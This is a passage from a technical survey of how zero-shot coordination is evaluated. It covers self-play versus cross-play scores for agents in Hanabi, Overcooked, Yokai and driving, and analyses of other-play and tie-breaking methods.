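A current evaluation may use several of these. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports self-play, cross-play between seeds and "held-out" cross-play between methods, followed by tests with a human-proxy bot and with real people in Overcooked. For the human tests, it also reports how often the cooks block each other per delivery and how participants rate the collaboration on a seven-point scale. These measures can reveal differences between teams that deliver the same number of soups, such as one being much more frustrating to work in.

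The right test depends on which unfamiliar partners the agents will meet. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms whose self-driving cars must deal with each other in unfamiliar traffic. The firms can agree on a learning method but do not train their cars together. The aim is zero-shot coordination, cooperating well in the first episode with a partner never met in training. Testing between implementations comes closest to this situation, but most papers test only between seeds, which takes far less work.

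### What agreement between seeds can and cannot establish

Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between seeds "necessary, but not sufficient" for zero-shot coordination. Agents trained with different seeds of the same method share the task, the algorithm and the code. If they cannot work together, there is little reason to rely on them with partners who share less.

This argument is sound for a method, but a single agent can be an exception. When Alice's signals are the words "cat" and "dog", agents from the runs that happen to use them in their ordinary sense work perfectly with an English speaker, even though the method's cross-play score is near zero. An agent may also work well with people because it behaves differently from them. For example, an agent that always waits for the other side to call back after a dropped call does well with anyone who always calls, but fails with a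 copy of itself.

Agreement between seeds is not enough, because it can depend on something that only those runs share. For example, an algorithm that breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered lever would get a perfect cross-play score of 1. Treutlein and colleagues guard against this by applying a random symmetry of the task to each policy before pairing it, as if each laboratory had numbered the levers in its own way. The lowest-numbered lever is then usually a different lever for each player, and the score falls to 1/9.

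Relabelling does not catch every arbitrary convention. In the two-stage lever game, some runs learn to repeat a successful choice and others learn to switch. Treutlein and colleagues had each run train up to 32 policies and keep the one that a neural network with fixed random weights scored highest. The selected policies coordinated almost perfectly, even after relabelling, but they did so because every run used the same network. A laboratory with different random weights could have made the opposite choice. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that designers in a proper test should share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

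A self-play agent has even less in common with people than with agents trained from other seeds. Hu and colleagues tested a self-play Hanabi agent that averaged 20.99 points with agents from other seeds but 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club.

### Testing across implementations

Ideally, several laboratories would each write the same algorithm from scratch and then exchange agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) approximated this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the code themselves. They trained agents on Yokai with other-play, which discourages agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The underlying learning algorithm was independent PPO, a standard policy gradient method in which each agent learns from its own observations.

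Wolski and colleagues first compared three network architectures, each with two strengths of the bonus for random behaviour. The two architectures with memory did much better than the one without, and the stronger bonus helped all three. They then varied eight details that earlier work had found to matter: the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of hidden layers, the number of batches per update, the discount factor, two limits on the size of updates, and λ, which sets how heavily training relies on the critic. This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies in total. They discarded the 11 implementations that averaged below 5 in self-play, so that incompetent play would not be mistaken for a failure to coordinate, and paired the policies from the remaining 11.

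| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Changing the implementation thus lowered the average score by 0.04 points, well within the margin of error. Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding test. If one treats the two averages as independent, the data are still consistent with a small effect, anywhere from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.25. The result also covers only the additional effect of changing the code, and does not show that the agents played as well with strangers as with their training partners.

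Wolski and colleagues tested one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and they leave open whether the finding carries over to others. A result in Hanabi gives some reason to doubt that it does. Forkel and colleagues trained agents there with independent PPO but without other-play. When they lowered λ from 0.9 to 0.5, the self-play score hardly changed, from 24.47 to 24.43, while the cross-play score between seeds fell from 24.48 to 7.94. Two laboratories that chose different values of λ would have reached opposite conclusions about the same algorithm. The Yokai variants also came from one team with one understanding of the algorithm, whereas separate laboratories might disagree about bigger things, such as how to encode the observations or which symmetries the game has.

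### How many runs are enough?

In the Hanabi comparison above, the cross-play score of 7.94 came from four seeds and had a standard error of 9.60. Cross-play is harder to estimate than self-play because the uncertainty comes mostly from the training runs. Playing more games with the same agents does not reduce it.

Researchers often pair every run with every other and then compute the standard error as if the entries in the resulting matrix were independent. Forkel and colleagues point out that this is wrong, since entries in the same row or column share an agent. Suppose, for example, that one run in five is broken, a pair with a broken member scores 0, and every other pair scores 10. The true cross-play score is 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4. With eight runs, there are 56 off-diagonal entries, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.6. The true value is about 2.3, because each broken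 run sets 14 entries to 0.

Forkel and colleagues' remedy is to use each run in only one cross-play team. For m independent measurements of an n-player game, they train m × n joint policies, compute one cross-play score from each group of n, and divide the standard deviation of the m scores by √m. Eight runs of a two-player game then give four independent scores. In the example, the average of these scores has a typical error of 2.4, only slightly larger than that of the average over all 56 entries, and the formula gives a correct estimate of this error. Wolski and colleagues adopted this approach, taking one pairing per implementation from each seed. One of their implementations had three seeds noticeably weaker than the other five. In a full matrix, 36 of its 56 mixed entries would have involved at least one of the three, which could look like overwhelming evidence against the implementation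 even though it came from only three runs.

The correct method takes a lot of computing time. A five-player run in Hanabi took Forkel and colleagues more than 100 hours on one GPU, so ten independent measurements would take over 5,000 hours. Partly for this reason, they used the usual formula for their own main Hanabi results.

Wolski and colleagues also observe that cross-play scores tend to be multimodal, clustering around several separate values. The cat-or-dog game is the extreme case. A small sample of runs can miss a cluster. If each run has a 10% chance of learning an incompatible convention, a sample of eight runs will miss that convention 43% of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss it 4% of the time. Showing the whole matrix at least lets readers see whether an average of 5 comes from all pairs scoring 5 or from some pairs scoring 0 and others 10.

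### Partners from other algorithms

The organisers of a Hanabi competition in 2018 and 2019 ran one track in which programs played with copies of themselves and another in which they played with other entrants. The winning scores were 20.6 and 13.2. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, turned the second kind of test into a general measure. For an algorithm α and a pool of other algorithms, it is

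inter-XP(α) = E[ J(π₁, π′₂) ], where π comes from α and π′ from another algorithm in the pool.

Lucas and Allen also defined a one-sided version, in which the partners come only from algorithms not designed for playing with strangers. They gathered 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every pair play 2,500 games, for a total of almost 41 million. Most of the agents were built on SAD, a self-play method for Hanabi. The table covers four of the nine algorithms. "Extra task" means that the agents also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, and Any-Play is their own method, which trains an agent with a partner that keeps changing its style.

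| Algorithm | Self-play | Other seeds and networks | Other algorithms | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD, extra task, other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD, extra task, Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Agents from different runs of off-belief learning scored as well together as they did in self-play, but they had the lowest score of the nine algorithms when paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Off-belief learning reliably converges to one way of playing, which the other agents in the pool had not learned. SAD agents did better with agents from other algorithms than with other SAD agents. Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between cross-play scores within an algorithm and cross-play scores between algorithms was only 0.24. With nine data points, the true correlation could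 plausibly lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8, but the off-belief learning result is clear without this estimate.

Whether a low score between algorithms is a fault depends on the pool of agents. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools are not comparable and that a pool can favour one family of methods. Of the 104 agents they took from earlier work, 74 used SAD and only five used off-belief learning, so most SAD variants were paired with many agents trained by similar methods.

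The lever game shows how much the pool can change the ranking. If each self-play agent in the pool always pulls one particular 1-point lever out of the nine, an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0, while one that picks a 1-point lever at random scores 1/9. The 0.9 lever scores higher once more than about 11% of the pool pulls it. Treutlein and colleagues note that training against the original pool would produce the random agent, although pulling the 0.9 lever is the better choice if the partner is also trying to coordinate with strangers. The one-sided measure has the same difficulty because partners with private codes may be impossible for anyone to work with. Even the best algorithm earned only 7.4 points with them.

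Chirra and colleagues raise a related objection to held-out pools, that a varied collection of unseen agents need not resemble the partners an agent will really meet. They therefore limited their held-out tests to bots trained on records of human Hanabi games and a bot that follows human conventions. That choice suits an agent meant for human partners, but for one firm's self-driving cars, the relevant pool would be other firms' cars.

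## Results for trained agents in Hanabi, Overcooked, Yokai and driving

Most published cross-play scores for neural networks come from the games Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai. In all three, agents trained by plain self-play usually lose a large part of their score when they play with unfamiliar partners. How much they lose depends heavily on the training method, and sometimes on a single setting. In one recent driving study, agents trained by self-play lost almost nothing with unfamiliar partners.

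### Hanabi with other self-play agents

Hanabi players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. Each card they add earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of shared tokens to give a hint. A hint points out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. If a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

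Taken literally, a hint in Hanabi conveys only a colour or a number. Because hints are scarce, a team scores more if its hints carry a second meaning, such as "play this card" or "discard your oldest card".

In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with SAD, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They used four network designs with three seeds each, and every pair of models played 10,000 games. The models averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with each other. Leaving out the worst model raises the cross-play average only to 3.02, so one failed run does not explain the low score.

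To see what the agents' signals meant, Hu and colleagues examined the model with the best cross-play score and the partner it did worst with. They recorded 1,000 self-play games for each and counted how often each action followed each hint. They found the clash described earlier, in which the hint one agent used to mean "discard your first card" meant "play your second card" to its partner. The partner then plays a card that nobody has recommended. If that card doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and losing three lives ends the game.

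### A self-play agent with human partners

Hu and colleagues then tested a self-play agent with people, choosing it from a set of published models by its cross-play score. It averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with models that differed from it only in their seed. The 20 human players came from a board game club and knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with this agent and one with a second bot, in alternating order and without any information about either.

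With the self-play agent, people averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The sample was only 20 games, but the standard error of 1.18 puts the true average between about 7 and 12, far below 20.99. Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing the last life, whereas many researchers score such games as zero. Under that stricter rule, only three of the 20 games would have earned any points, and the average could have been at most 3.75.

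The players' limited skill cannot explain the whole loss, because the same people scored considerably more on the same decks with the second bot, which Hu and colleagues had trained with other-play. The test included no games between two humans for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the loss, if any, was due to skill.

A better explanation is that the models' shared network design, learning algorithm and code steered most runs towards similar signals, which a person playing a first game could not know. As a forecast of the score with human partners, 20.99 would have been wrong by more than 11 points.

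### Hanabi in 2026

Independent PPO has since become a standard baseline. Chirra and colleagues took four agents that Forkel and colleagues had trained with it and tested them with several kinds of partner:

| Partner | Average score | Standard error | Partner's score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own training partner | 24.53 | 0.02 | – |
| Agents from other seeds | 15.63 | 2.13 | – |
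| Human-proxy bots | 13.60 | 1.54 | 23.80 |
| Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows human conventions | 3.96 | 0.48 | 21.05 |

The human-proxy bots come from the public benchmark AH2AC2 and learned from records of more than 147,000 human games. Members of the Hanabi community wrote the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the first level of the H-group conventions, a system that experienced players publish and teach to newcomers. Both types of bot play well with their own kind, so weak partners don't explain the low scores. Chirra and colleagues score a game as zero if the team loses all its lives, which makes 3.96 harder to compare with the 9.15 from 2020.

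The same agents score 13.60 with a human-proxy bot, which copies recorded human moves, and 3.96 with Will-Hanabi, which follows human conventions more strictly. The human-proxy bot tends to reproduce common moves more accurately than rare ones, whereas Will-Hanabi applies its rules every time. If a self-play agent gives a hint that means "play" under those rules, Will-Hanabi will presumably play the card, whatever the agent intended. A good score with a human-proxy bot may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would do with people who have learned a particular system.

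### Why the gap differs so much between methods

SAD lost 89% of its score in cross-play, while independent PPO lost 36% in the comparison above. Both are trained to maximise the same expected return, and both score close to 25 in self-play. The table shows more variants of both methods. The SAD models differ in seed and network design, while the PPO agents differ only in seed. In the PPO rows, a lower λ means that training relies more on the critic and less on observed rewards.

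| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Independent PPO, λ = 0 | 22.75 | 18.04 |
| Independent PPO, λ = 0.5 | 24.43 | 5.58 |
| Independent PPO, λ = 0.8 | 24.41 | 14.36 |
| Independent PPO, λ = 0.9 | 24.18 | 22.78 |
| Independent PPO, λ = 0.95 | 24.16 | 22.59 |
| Independent PPO, λ = 1 | 23.52 | 23.14 |

The self-play scores are all within two points of each other, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 23.14. An engineer who tuned λ by self-play score would choose 0.5, which has the lowest cross-play score of the six settings. Choosing λ = 1 instead would have lowered the self-play score by 0.9 points and raised the score with partners from other seeds by more than 17 points.

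The extra task that helped SAD so much was predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, safe to discard or still unknown. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards, and this knowledge is the same for every partner. The task did not help in every run. Without the worst of the 12 models, the cross-play average rises from 17.65 to 21.09, so that model must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven, although it played well enough with its own partner not to lower the self-play average.

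Forkel and colleagues attribute the effect of λ to errors in the critic. Suppose the random initial weights make the critic slightly overestimate the value of positions that follow a red hint. Training that relies on the critic then reinforces red hints, although they are no better than blue ones, and red starts to acquire a special role. Another seed produces a different error, which favours a different colour. Observed rewards don't have this bias, so a higher λ, which gives them more weight, keeps the colours equal for longer. They are also noisier, which is probably why the self-play score drops at λ = 1.

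This account fits the results from λ = 0.5 upwards better than the result at λ = 0, where training relies completely on the critic but cross-play is still 18.04. The exception may be due to chance, since each setting had only four seeds and the standard errors are about 8 points at λ = 0.5 and 6.5 at λ = 0.8. The contrast between these two settings and those from 0.9 upwards is suggestive, but the exact order of the lower settings is not reliable.

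Forkel and colleagues also found that agents that receive only the latest observation and the partner's last action do much worse in cross-play than agents that remember the whole game. They suggest that memoryless agents have to convey everything in a single move, which forces them to use very specialised codes. An agent with memory can combine several ordinary hints. The amount of random behaviour during training has an even larger effect, and Forkel and colleagues used it to close the gap almost completely.

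None of these choices changes the self-play objective, but they affect whether different runs tend to find similar policies.

### Locating the conventions

A low cross-play score shows that partners misunderstood each other, but not which signals they misunderstood. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal identified the signals using their measure of reliance on conventions, which compares the failures a literal reader would expect with those that occurred.

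Suppose the blue stack is empty, no blue cards are in view, and a hint has marked one card as blue. Three of the ten blue cards are 1s, so playing the card has a 70% chance of failing if the hint means only "this is blue". If the partners hint blue only when the card is playable, playing it never fails. The difference of 70 percentage points is the "convention gap" for this kind of play.

Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to 425 games by 155 people on a Hanabi website and to agents trained by off-belief learning, which can read more into hints at each higher level. The results show how much of a strong agent's play can rest on conventions, and how these conventions compare with human ones. They do not show which codes plain self-play would invent, because these agents were not trained by plain self-play. The table covers the highest level, 5, and its last row overlaps with the others.

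| When the card was played | Agents: share of plays | Agents: gap (points) | People: share of plays | People: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint on it | 40.4% | 40.3 | 29.0% | 40.9 |
| Right after a number hint on it | 24.3% | 11.9 | 24.5% | 20.1 |
| Some time after a hint on it | 33.7% | 6.4 | 41.1% | 16.8 |
| Never hinted, newest card | 0.8% | 23.5 | 2.9% | 48.8 |
| Never hinted, older card | 0.7% | 18.3 | 2.5% | 43.2 |
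| Right after a colour hint on a different card | 0.28% | 13.7 | 2.64% | 61.3 |

The agents rely mainly on one simple convention, which is that a card that has just received a colour hint is playable. By a literal reading of the hints, plays of these cards should fail 41.1% of the time, but they failed 0.8% of the time. These plays account for three quarters of the agents' total gap. People use the same convention and benefit just as much when they do.

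The largest difference is in the last row. Experienced players teach a move called the finesse, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. The clearest cases are 193 plays in which a player played a card that had never been hinted, immediately after a colour hint on a different card. A player who took hints literally would expect 69.6% of these plays to fail, but 5.7% did. The agents almost never made such plays. An agent that doesn't know the finesse would miss some of a human partner's instructions, and its ordinary hints could lead the partner to play a card it didn't mean to recommend.

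A second collection of 1,858 human games gave nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.97 across situations. Both collections come from the same community, which teaches its conventions, so they describe trained players better than people in general. Human-proxy bots, which are programs that imitate human play, reproduced the common conventions but did not reproduce the ones that only people use. This supports the suspicion that these bots are easier partners for an agent than the players whose games they learned from.

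The people had a larger convention gap than the level-5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points against 24.16. A large gap in one situation also does not mean that the team depends on the convention used there. When Fukushima and Puphal forbade level-5 agents to play a card immediately after a colour hint on it, the score fell by only 2.03 points. The agents mostly played the same cards a turn later, so the hint kept its meaning. The score fell by 5.77 points when the agents had to learn more about such cards before playing them.

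Other experiments gave a similar result. Banning the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but banning all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Most of the loss from each single ban came from disturbing the game, since random bans of the same frequency lowered the score nearly as much. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to make a self-play agent compatible with strangers, because removing the one signal that caused a visible clash may only move the private meaning to another signal. However, Fukushima and Puphal did not retrain the agents, and agents that could adjust to a ban might lose less.

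### Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks move around a small kitchen, put ingredients into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for points. They cannot walk through each other, so they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used Overcooked to test how well agents cooperate with people. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with such a model. An experiment with real people showed the same pattern less strongly. Fukushima and Puphal credit this study with establishing the now common practice of using imitations of human players in place of people.

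Gessler and colleagues redesigned the kitchens because unfamiliar situations caused most of the failure in the original ones, so a method could get a high cross-play score just by training on more varied states. In their version, Overcooked V2, one cook may have to learn the recipe from the other, and a wrong soup costs points. Chirra and colleagues reprint the results for ten self-play runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

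| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 ± 19 | 36 ± 82 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 ± 4 | 40 ± 61 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 ± 10 | −55 ± 124 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 ± 10 | −12 ± 75 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 ± 22 | −81 ± 99 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 ± 12 | −30 ± 96 |

In four of the six Overcooked kitchens, mixed teams of trained agents scored below 0, the score two agents would get by standing still for the whole episode. This was partly because they efficiently delivered soups that the customer had not ordered.

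Self-play scores hardly varied, so nearly every run learned to do the task with its own partner. Cross-play scores had a standard deviation as high as 124 points around an average of −55, which suggests that some pairs were compatible by chance while others failed badly, like the blocks of 10s and −10s in the cat-or-dog game.

The two "Test-time" kitchens are meant to require cooks to establish a convention during the episode. Self-play agents can avoid this with their own partners because they already share one from training. The self-play score of 145 in the simple kitchen therefore does not show that the agents can establish a convention during an episode, and the −81 suggests that they cannot.

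Each of these kitchens focuses on one difficulty. Chirra and colleagues also designed two kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, that pose more open-ended problems. Agents trained there by self-play with independent PPO scored 90 in Block Grid and 80 in Pipeline Cook with their own partners, but only 31 and 36 with partners from other seeds. They lost more than half their score but stayed above zero, so the worst results in Overcooked V2 may be partly due to kitchens in which one misunderstanding ruins everything that follows.

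### Yokai

Yokai relies on memory and movement instead of spoken or written hints. The players share a grid of face-down cards in several colours and win by gathering each colour into a group. They take turns peeking at cards and moving them, and each has to work out what the other knows from which cards that player looks at, moves and marks with hints.

In a small version with nine cards, in which the game keeps a record of what each agent has seen, independent PPO agents averaged 7.5 with their training partners (self-play) and 1.6 with new partners (cross-play). This gap is much larger than the standard errors, which were 0.3 and 0.2 over 12 seeds. Pairs of people, who had to remember the cards themselves, averaged 5.7 over 25 games, which is below the agents' self-play score but well above their cross-play score.

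With 16 cards, independent PPO scored 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play. Its agents did not learn a convention that could conflict with those of other agents.

The Yokai results make it less likely that the Hanabi results are peculiar to that game. Players in both games need to know what their partner knows. In Hanabi, most of the difficulty comes from private meanings attached to hints, but in Yokai moving a card can also carry a private meaning. In the nine-card version of Yokai, a larger bonus for random behaviour during training raised the cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1 without lowering the self-play score, so a training setting again accounts for a large part of the gap between the two scores.

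### A driving study with almost no gap

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found practically no difference between self-play and cross-play, even though traffic seems to offer many opportunities for conventions to clash, such as who gives way at a junction. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a driving program to a new city by letting copies of it drive among each other on a simulated map of that city. One of their tests moved the program from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left.

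For each move between cities, Wang and colleagues trained five seeds and let cars from each seed drive with cars from every other seed. Near the end of training for Singapore, 94.3% of cars reached their destination in both self-play and cross-play. For Boston, the best result was 88.5% in self-play and 88.2% in cross-play, and for Pittsburgh it was 86.2% and 85.8%. Across the 48 stages of training they compared, the two success rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

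The success rate alone is weak evidence, because the simulator lets cars drive on after a collision, so a car can crash and still count as successful. Wang and colleagues also scored how closely the traffic resembled recorded human driving, with double weight on collisions and on leaving the road. For Singapore, this realism score was 0.758 in both self-play and cross-play at the same stage.

NOMAD starts self-play from a policy trained to imitate recorded human drivers in the original city, rather than from random weights. During self-play, a penalty discourages the policy from abandoning actions to which the imitation policy gives high probability. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement between seeds to these two measures. This is plausible, because if every player in the lever game began with a strong preference for lever 3 and was penalized for abandoning it, all runs would end at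 lever 3, whatever their seeds.

The task may also explain the result. The map prescribes the direction of traffic, so the agents do not have to work out a rule about which side of the road to use. They can see nearby vehicles and react to them, so they depend less on signals than Hanabi players do. The test scenes last nine seconds and typically contain three vehicles, some of them parked. Most of the difficulty is in following an unfamiliar road, which has little to do with the partner. When the Boston policy was tested in Singapore without further training, 36% of cars failed by leaving the road and only about 4% by colliding.

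The driving task also isn't a Dec-POMDP, because the cars don't share a reward. Each car earns 1 for reaching its own destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Their interests mostly agree, since a crash is bad for everyone involved, but no car gains by helping another reach its destination. The driving agents therefore have less reason to develop the elaborate teamwork that makes Hanabi agents so dependent on their partners.

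Wang and colleagues also trained five policies from random weights, without the imitation policy or the penalty. These reached their destinations about 99% of the time but drove less like people, with a realism score of roughly 0.65 to 0.70 instead of 0.76. If cars from different runs also drove well together, the task would be the main explanation for their compatibility, whereas if they got in each other's way, the human starting point would be the main explanation for the earlier result. They report no cross-play between these five policies, so their study shows that self-play can produce compatible agents, but not which part of the setup is responsible.

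Wang and colleagues did test NOMAD's cars among recorded human traffic, where every other vehicle repeats a real driver's path. The success rate fell. They attribute this to habits from self-play, such as merging as if the other car will make room. The recorded cars cannot make room, so real drivers might well be easier to deal with.

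## Objectives that score a policy with unfamiliar partners

Self-play maximises the expected return J of an agent paired with its own training partner. The two main alternatives also maximise J, but with different partners. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, pairs the agent with copies of its training partner that have been randomly relabelled using the task's symmetries. This relies on the assumption that unfamiliar partners were trained with the same method and the same symmetries. Population training pairs the agent with a pool of separately trained policies, on the assumption that unfamiliar partners will resemble those in the pool.

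### Averaging over relabelled partners

Let Φ be the set of all symmetries of a task, including the one that changes nothing. The other-play value of a two-player joint policy π is

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

The cat-or-dog game with equally likely pets has four symmetries: exchange the signals, exchange the pets, do both, or do neither. Two of the four turn a signalling code into its opposite, so a team that relies on a code earns 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an other-play value of 0. A team in which Alice reveals the pet earns 7 under all four. Revealing therefore scores higher than a code under other-play because it avoids the clash between codes, although it scores 3 points lower in self-play.

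Hu and colleagues prove that J_OP(π) is also the expected return of two agents who each draw a relabelling of their policy at random, independently, and keep to it for the whole episode. The proof uses two facts. Relabelling both agents' policies with the same symmetry ψ leaves J unchanged. And if φ runs through all the symmetries, then "φ followed by ψ" runs through all of them too, each exactly once. So

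average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

= average over ψ and φ of J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂)))

= average over ψ and χ of J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂)),

where χ stands for "φ followed by ψ" and is independent of ψ. The last line is the return of two independent, uniform mixtures of relabelled policies. It describes two laboratories that have found the same solution but have each labelled the task in their own way. Since two such mixtures form an ordinary pairing of agents, J_OP can never exceed J*.

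In the lever game, suppose the two players pull 1-point levers with total probabilities s and t, and the 0.9 lever otherwise. Relabelling spreads the partner's share t evenly over the nine 1-point levers, so

J_OP = st/9 + 0.9 × (1 − s)(1 − t).

The maximum other-play value is 0.9, which the players reach by both always pulling the 0.9 lever. Always pulling one particular 1-point lever earns 1 in self-play but has an other-play value of only 1/9. That policy is still a local optimum, because a player who switches to the 0.9 lever alone gains nothing. In Hu and colleagues' runs, however, the agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

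Training needs only a small addition to self-play, and the learning algorithm stays the same. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent. It uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes and translates the agent's actions back before they take effect. In Hanabi, where the symmetries are the permutations of the colours, one player's red may be the other player's green. A private meaning for "red" no longer helps, because the partner may receive the hint as a different colour.

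### How well other-play works

Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD in Hanabi, with and without the extra prediction task, and again trained 12 models of each kind.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD, other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD, extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, extra task, other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

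Other-play barely lowered self-play scores. The models with the simplest network coordinated nearly perfectly with each other, but models with larger networks learned more varied strategies and did worse in cross-play. Relabelling colours also does not prevent private conventions that treat all colours alike, such as one model's use of any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

The 20 people who averaged 9.15 points with a self-play bot averaged 15.75 with an other-play bot, and they lost all three lives in 45% of games instead of 85%. Two people played each deck, one with each bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. This is good evidence that the other-play bot suited people better. It does not isolate the effect of other-play, because the self-play bot was a published model, whereas Hu and colleagues trained the other-play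 bot themselves, with twice the simulation speed. In earlier work, a hand-written bot designed for human partners averaged about 15 points.

The size of the gain depends on the learning algorithm. Muglich and colleagues combined other-play with independent PPO in Hanabi, using all 120 colour permutations, and the cross-play score rose only from 4.02 to 8.61. Chirra and colleagues reprint results for the nine-card version of Yokai, where other-play raised cross-play from 1.6 to 4.8 and lowered self-play from 7.5 to 6.6. When the agents had to remember the cards themselves, other-play scored 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play.

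Overcooked V2 was harder still. Other-play raised the average cross-play score over plain self-play in all six kitchens, by between 3 and 78 points, but the score stayed below zero in three of them. Its best cross-play score was 62, in a kitchen where teams trained together by plain self-play earned 195. Other-play also lowered the self-play score in every kitchen. Gessler and colleagues found that the tested methods struggled most where the cooks have to establish a convention during the episode, since no fixed way of acting suits every partner there.

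### The label-free coordination problem

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method two designers could agree on if they share no labels for the task. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this claim to test it. In their label-free coordination game, each player is a designer who receives the same Dec-POMDP with randomly chosen labels. Each designer uses a learning algorithm to train a complete joint policy. The policies are then translated back to the original labels, and one agent from each designer joins the team. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest return when every designer uses it.

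Other-play solves this problem if all the policies that maximise J_OP work well together. The two-stage lever game, where players earn 1 for each match and lose 1 for each mismatch, is a counterexample. Without labels, the first choice is a coin toss. Consider two policies that differ only in what the players do after a match:

- "Repeat": both pull the same lever again.
- "Switch": both pull the other lever.

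After a mismatch, both policies choose at random.

If both players use "repeat", they match in the first round half the time and earn 2 in total. Otherwise they lose 1 in the first round and average 0 in the second. The expected return is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, the same as when both use "switch". If one repeats and the other switches, players who match in the first round always mismatch in the second and earn 0 in total. The expected return is then ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

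No policy has an other-play value above 0.5. After a match, the second round can add at most 1. After a mismatch, it can't add anything on average. Treutlein and colleagues also count exchanging the two players as a symmetry, so both players stay with their lever with the same probability x. They match only if exactly one of them changes levers, which has probability 2x(1 − x), at most one half. "Repeat" and "switch" are therefore both optimal for other-play.

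An other-play algorithm may learn either one. If it learns each equally often, its cross-play score is 0, although each team earns 0.5 with its own members. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, some independent runs learned one and some learned the other. The researchers suggest that this problem, rather than a failure of training, may explain why SAD with other-play still scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

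### Tie-breaking, and why it does not settle the matter

Other-play with tie-breaking adds a rule for choosing among the optimal policies. The rule must select exactly one policy, counting relabelled versions as the same, and must not depend on labels. In the two-stage game, a rule that selects the policy whose successive actions are more strongly correlated would choose "repeat".

For larger tasks, Treutlein and colleagues used the random network mentioned earlier to score each history, then averaged the scores for each policy. They removed the labels by replacing each one with its order of first appearance. Pulling lever 2 twice and pulling lever 1 twice both become "0, 0", while switching levers becomes "0, 1".

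Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free coordination problem. It is also a Nash equilibrium for all designers to use it, because no designer gains by being the only one to switch algorithms. The best achievable value equals the highest other-play value, which is 0.5 in the two-stage game.

They nevertheless reject it as an answer to zero-shot coordination. A different rule could select "switch" instead of "repeat", so designers would still need an arbitrary agreement, now about how to rank policies instead of which policy to use. This may be acceptable if a central authority can publish the rule, or if all designers share a natural preference for simple behaviour, but two strangers may have neither such an authority nor a shared preference.

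Sometimes every policy that other-play could select is unsatisfactory. In a longer lever game, one player has an extra task in the third round, which makes the players distinguishable. Other-play uses this difference to decide who moves after a first-round mismatch, raising the average return for the first two rounds from 0.5 to 1. But the third-round task is no reason for one player rather than the other to move in the second round, so designers could easily assign the roles the other way round. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch. Randomising earns less, so an optimal solution to the label-free problem cannot do it, and they therefore conclude that the problem itself needs changing.

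### Symmetries that nobody has listed

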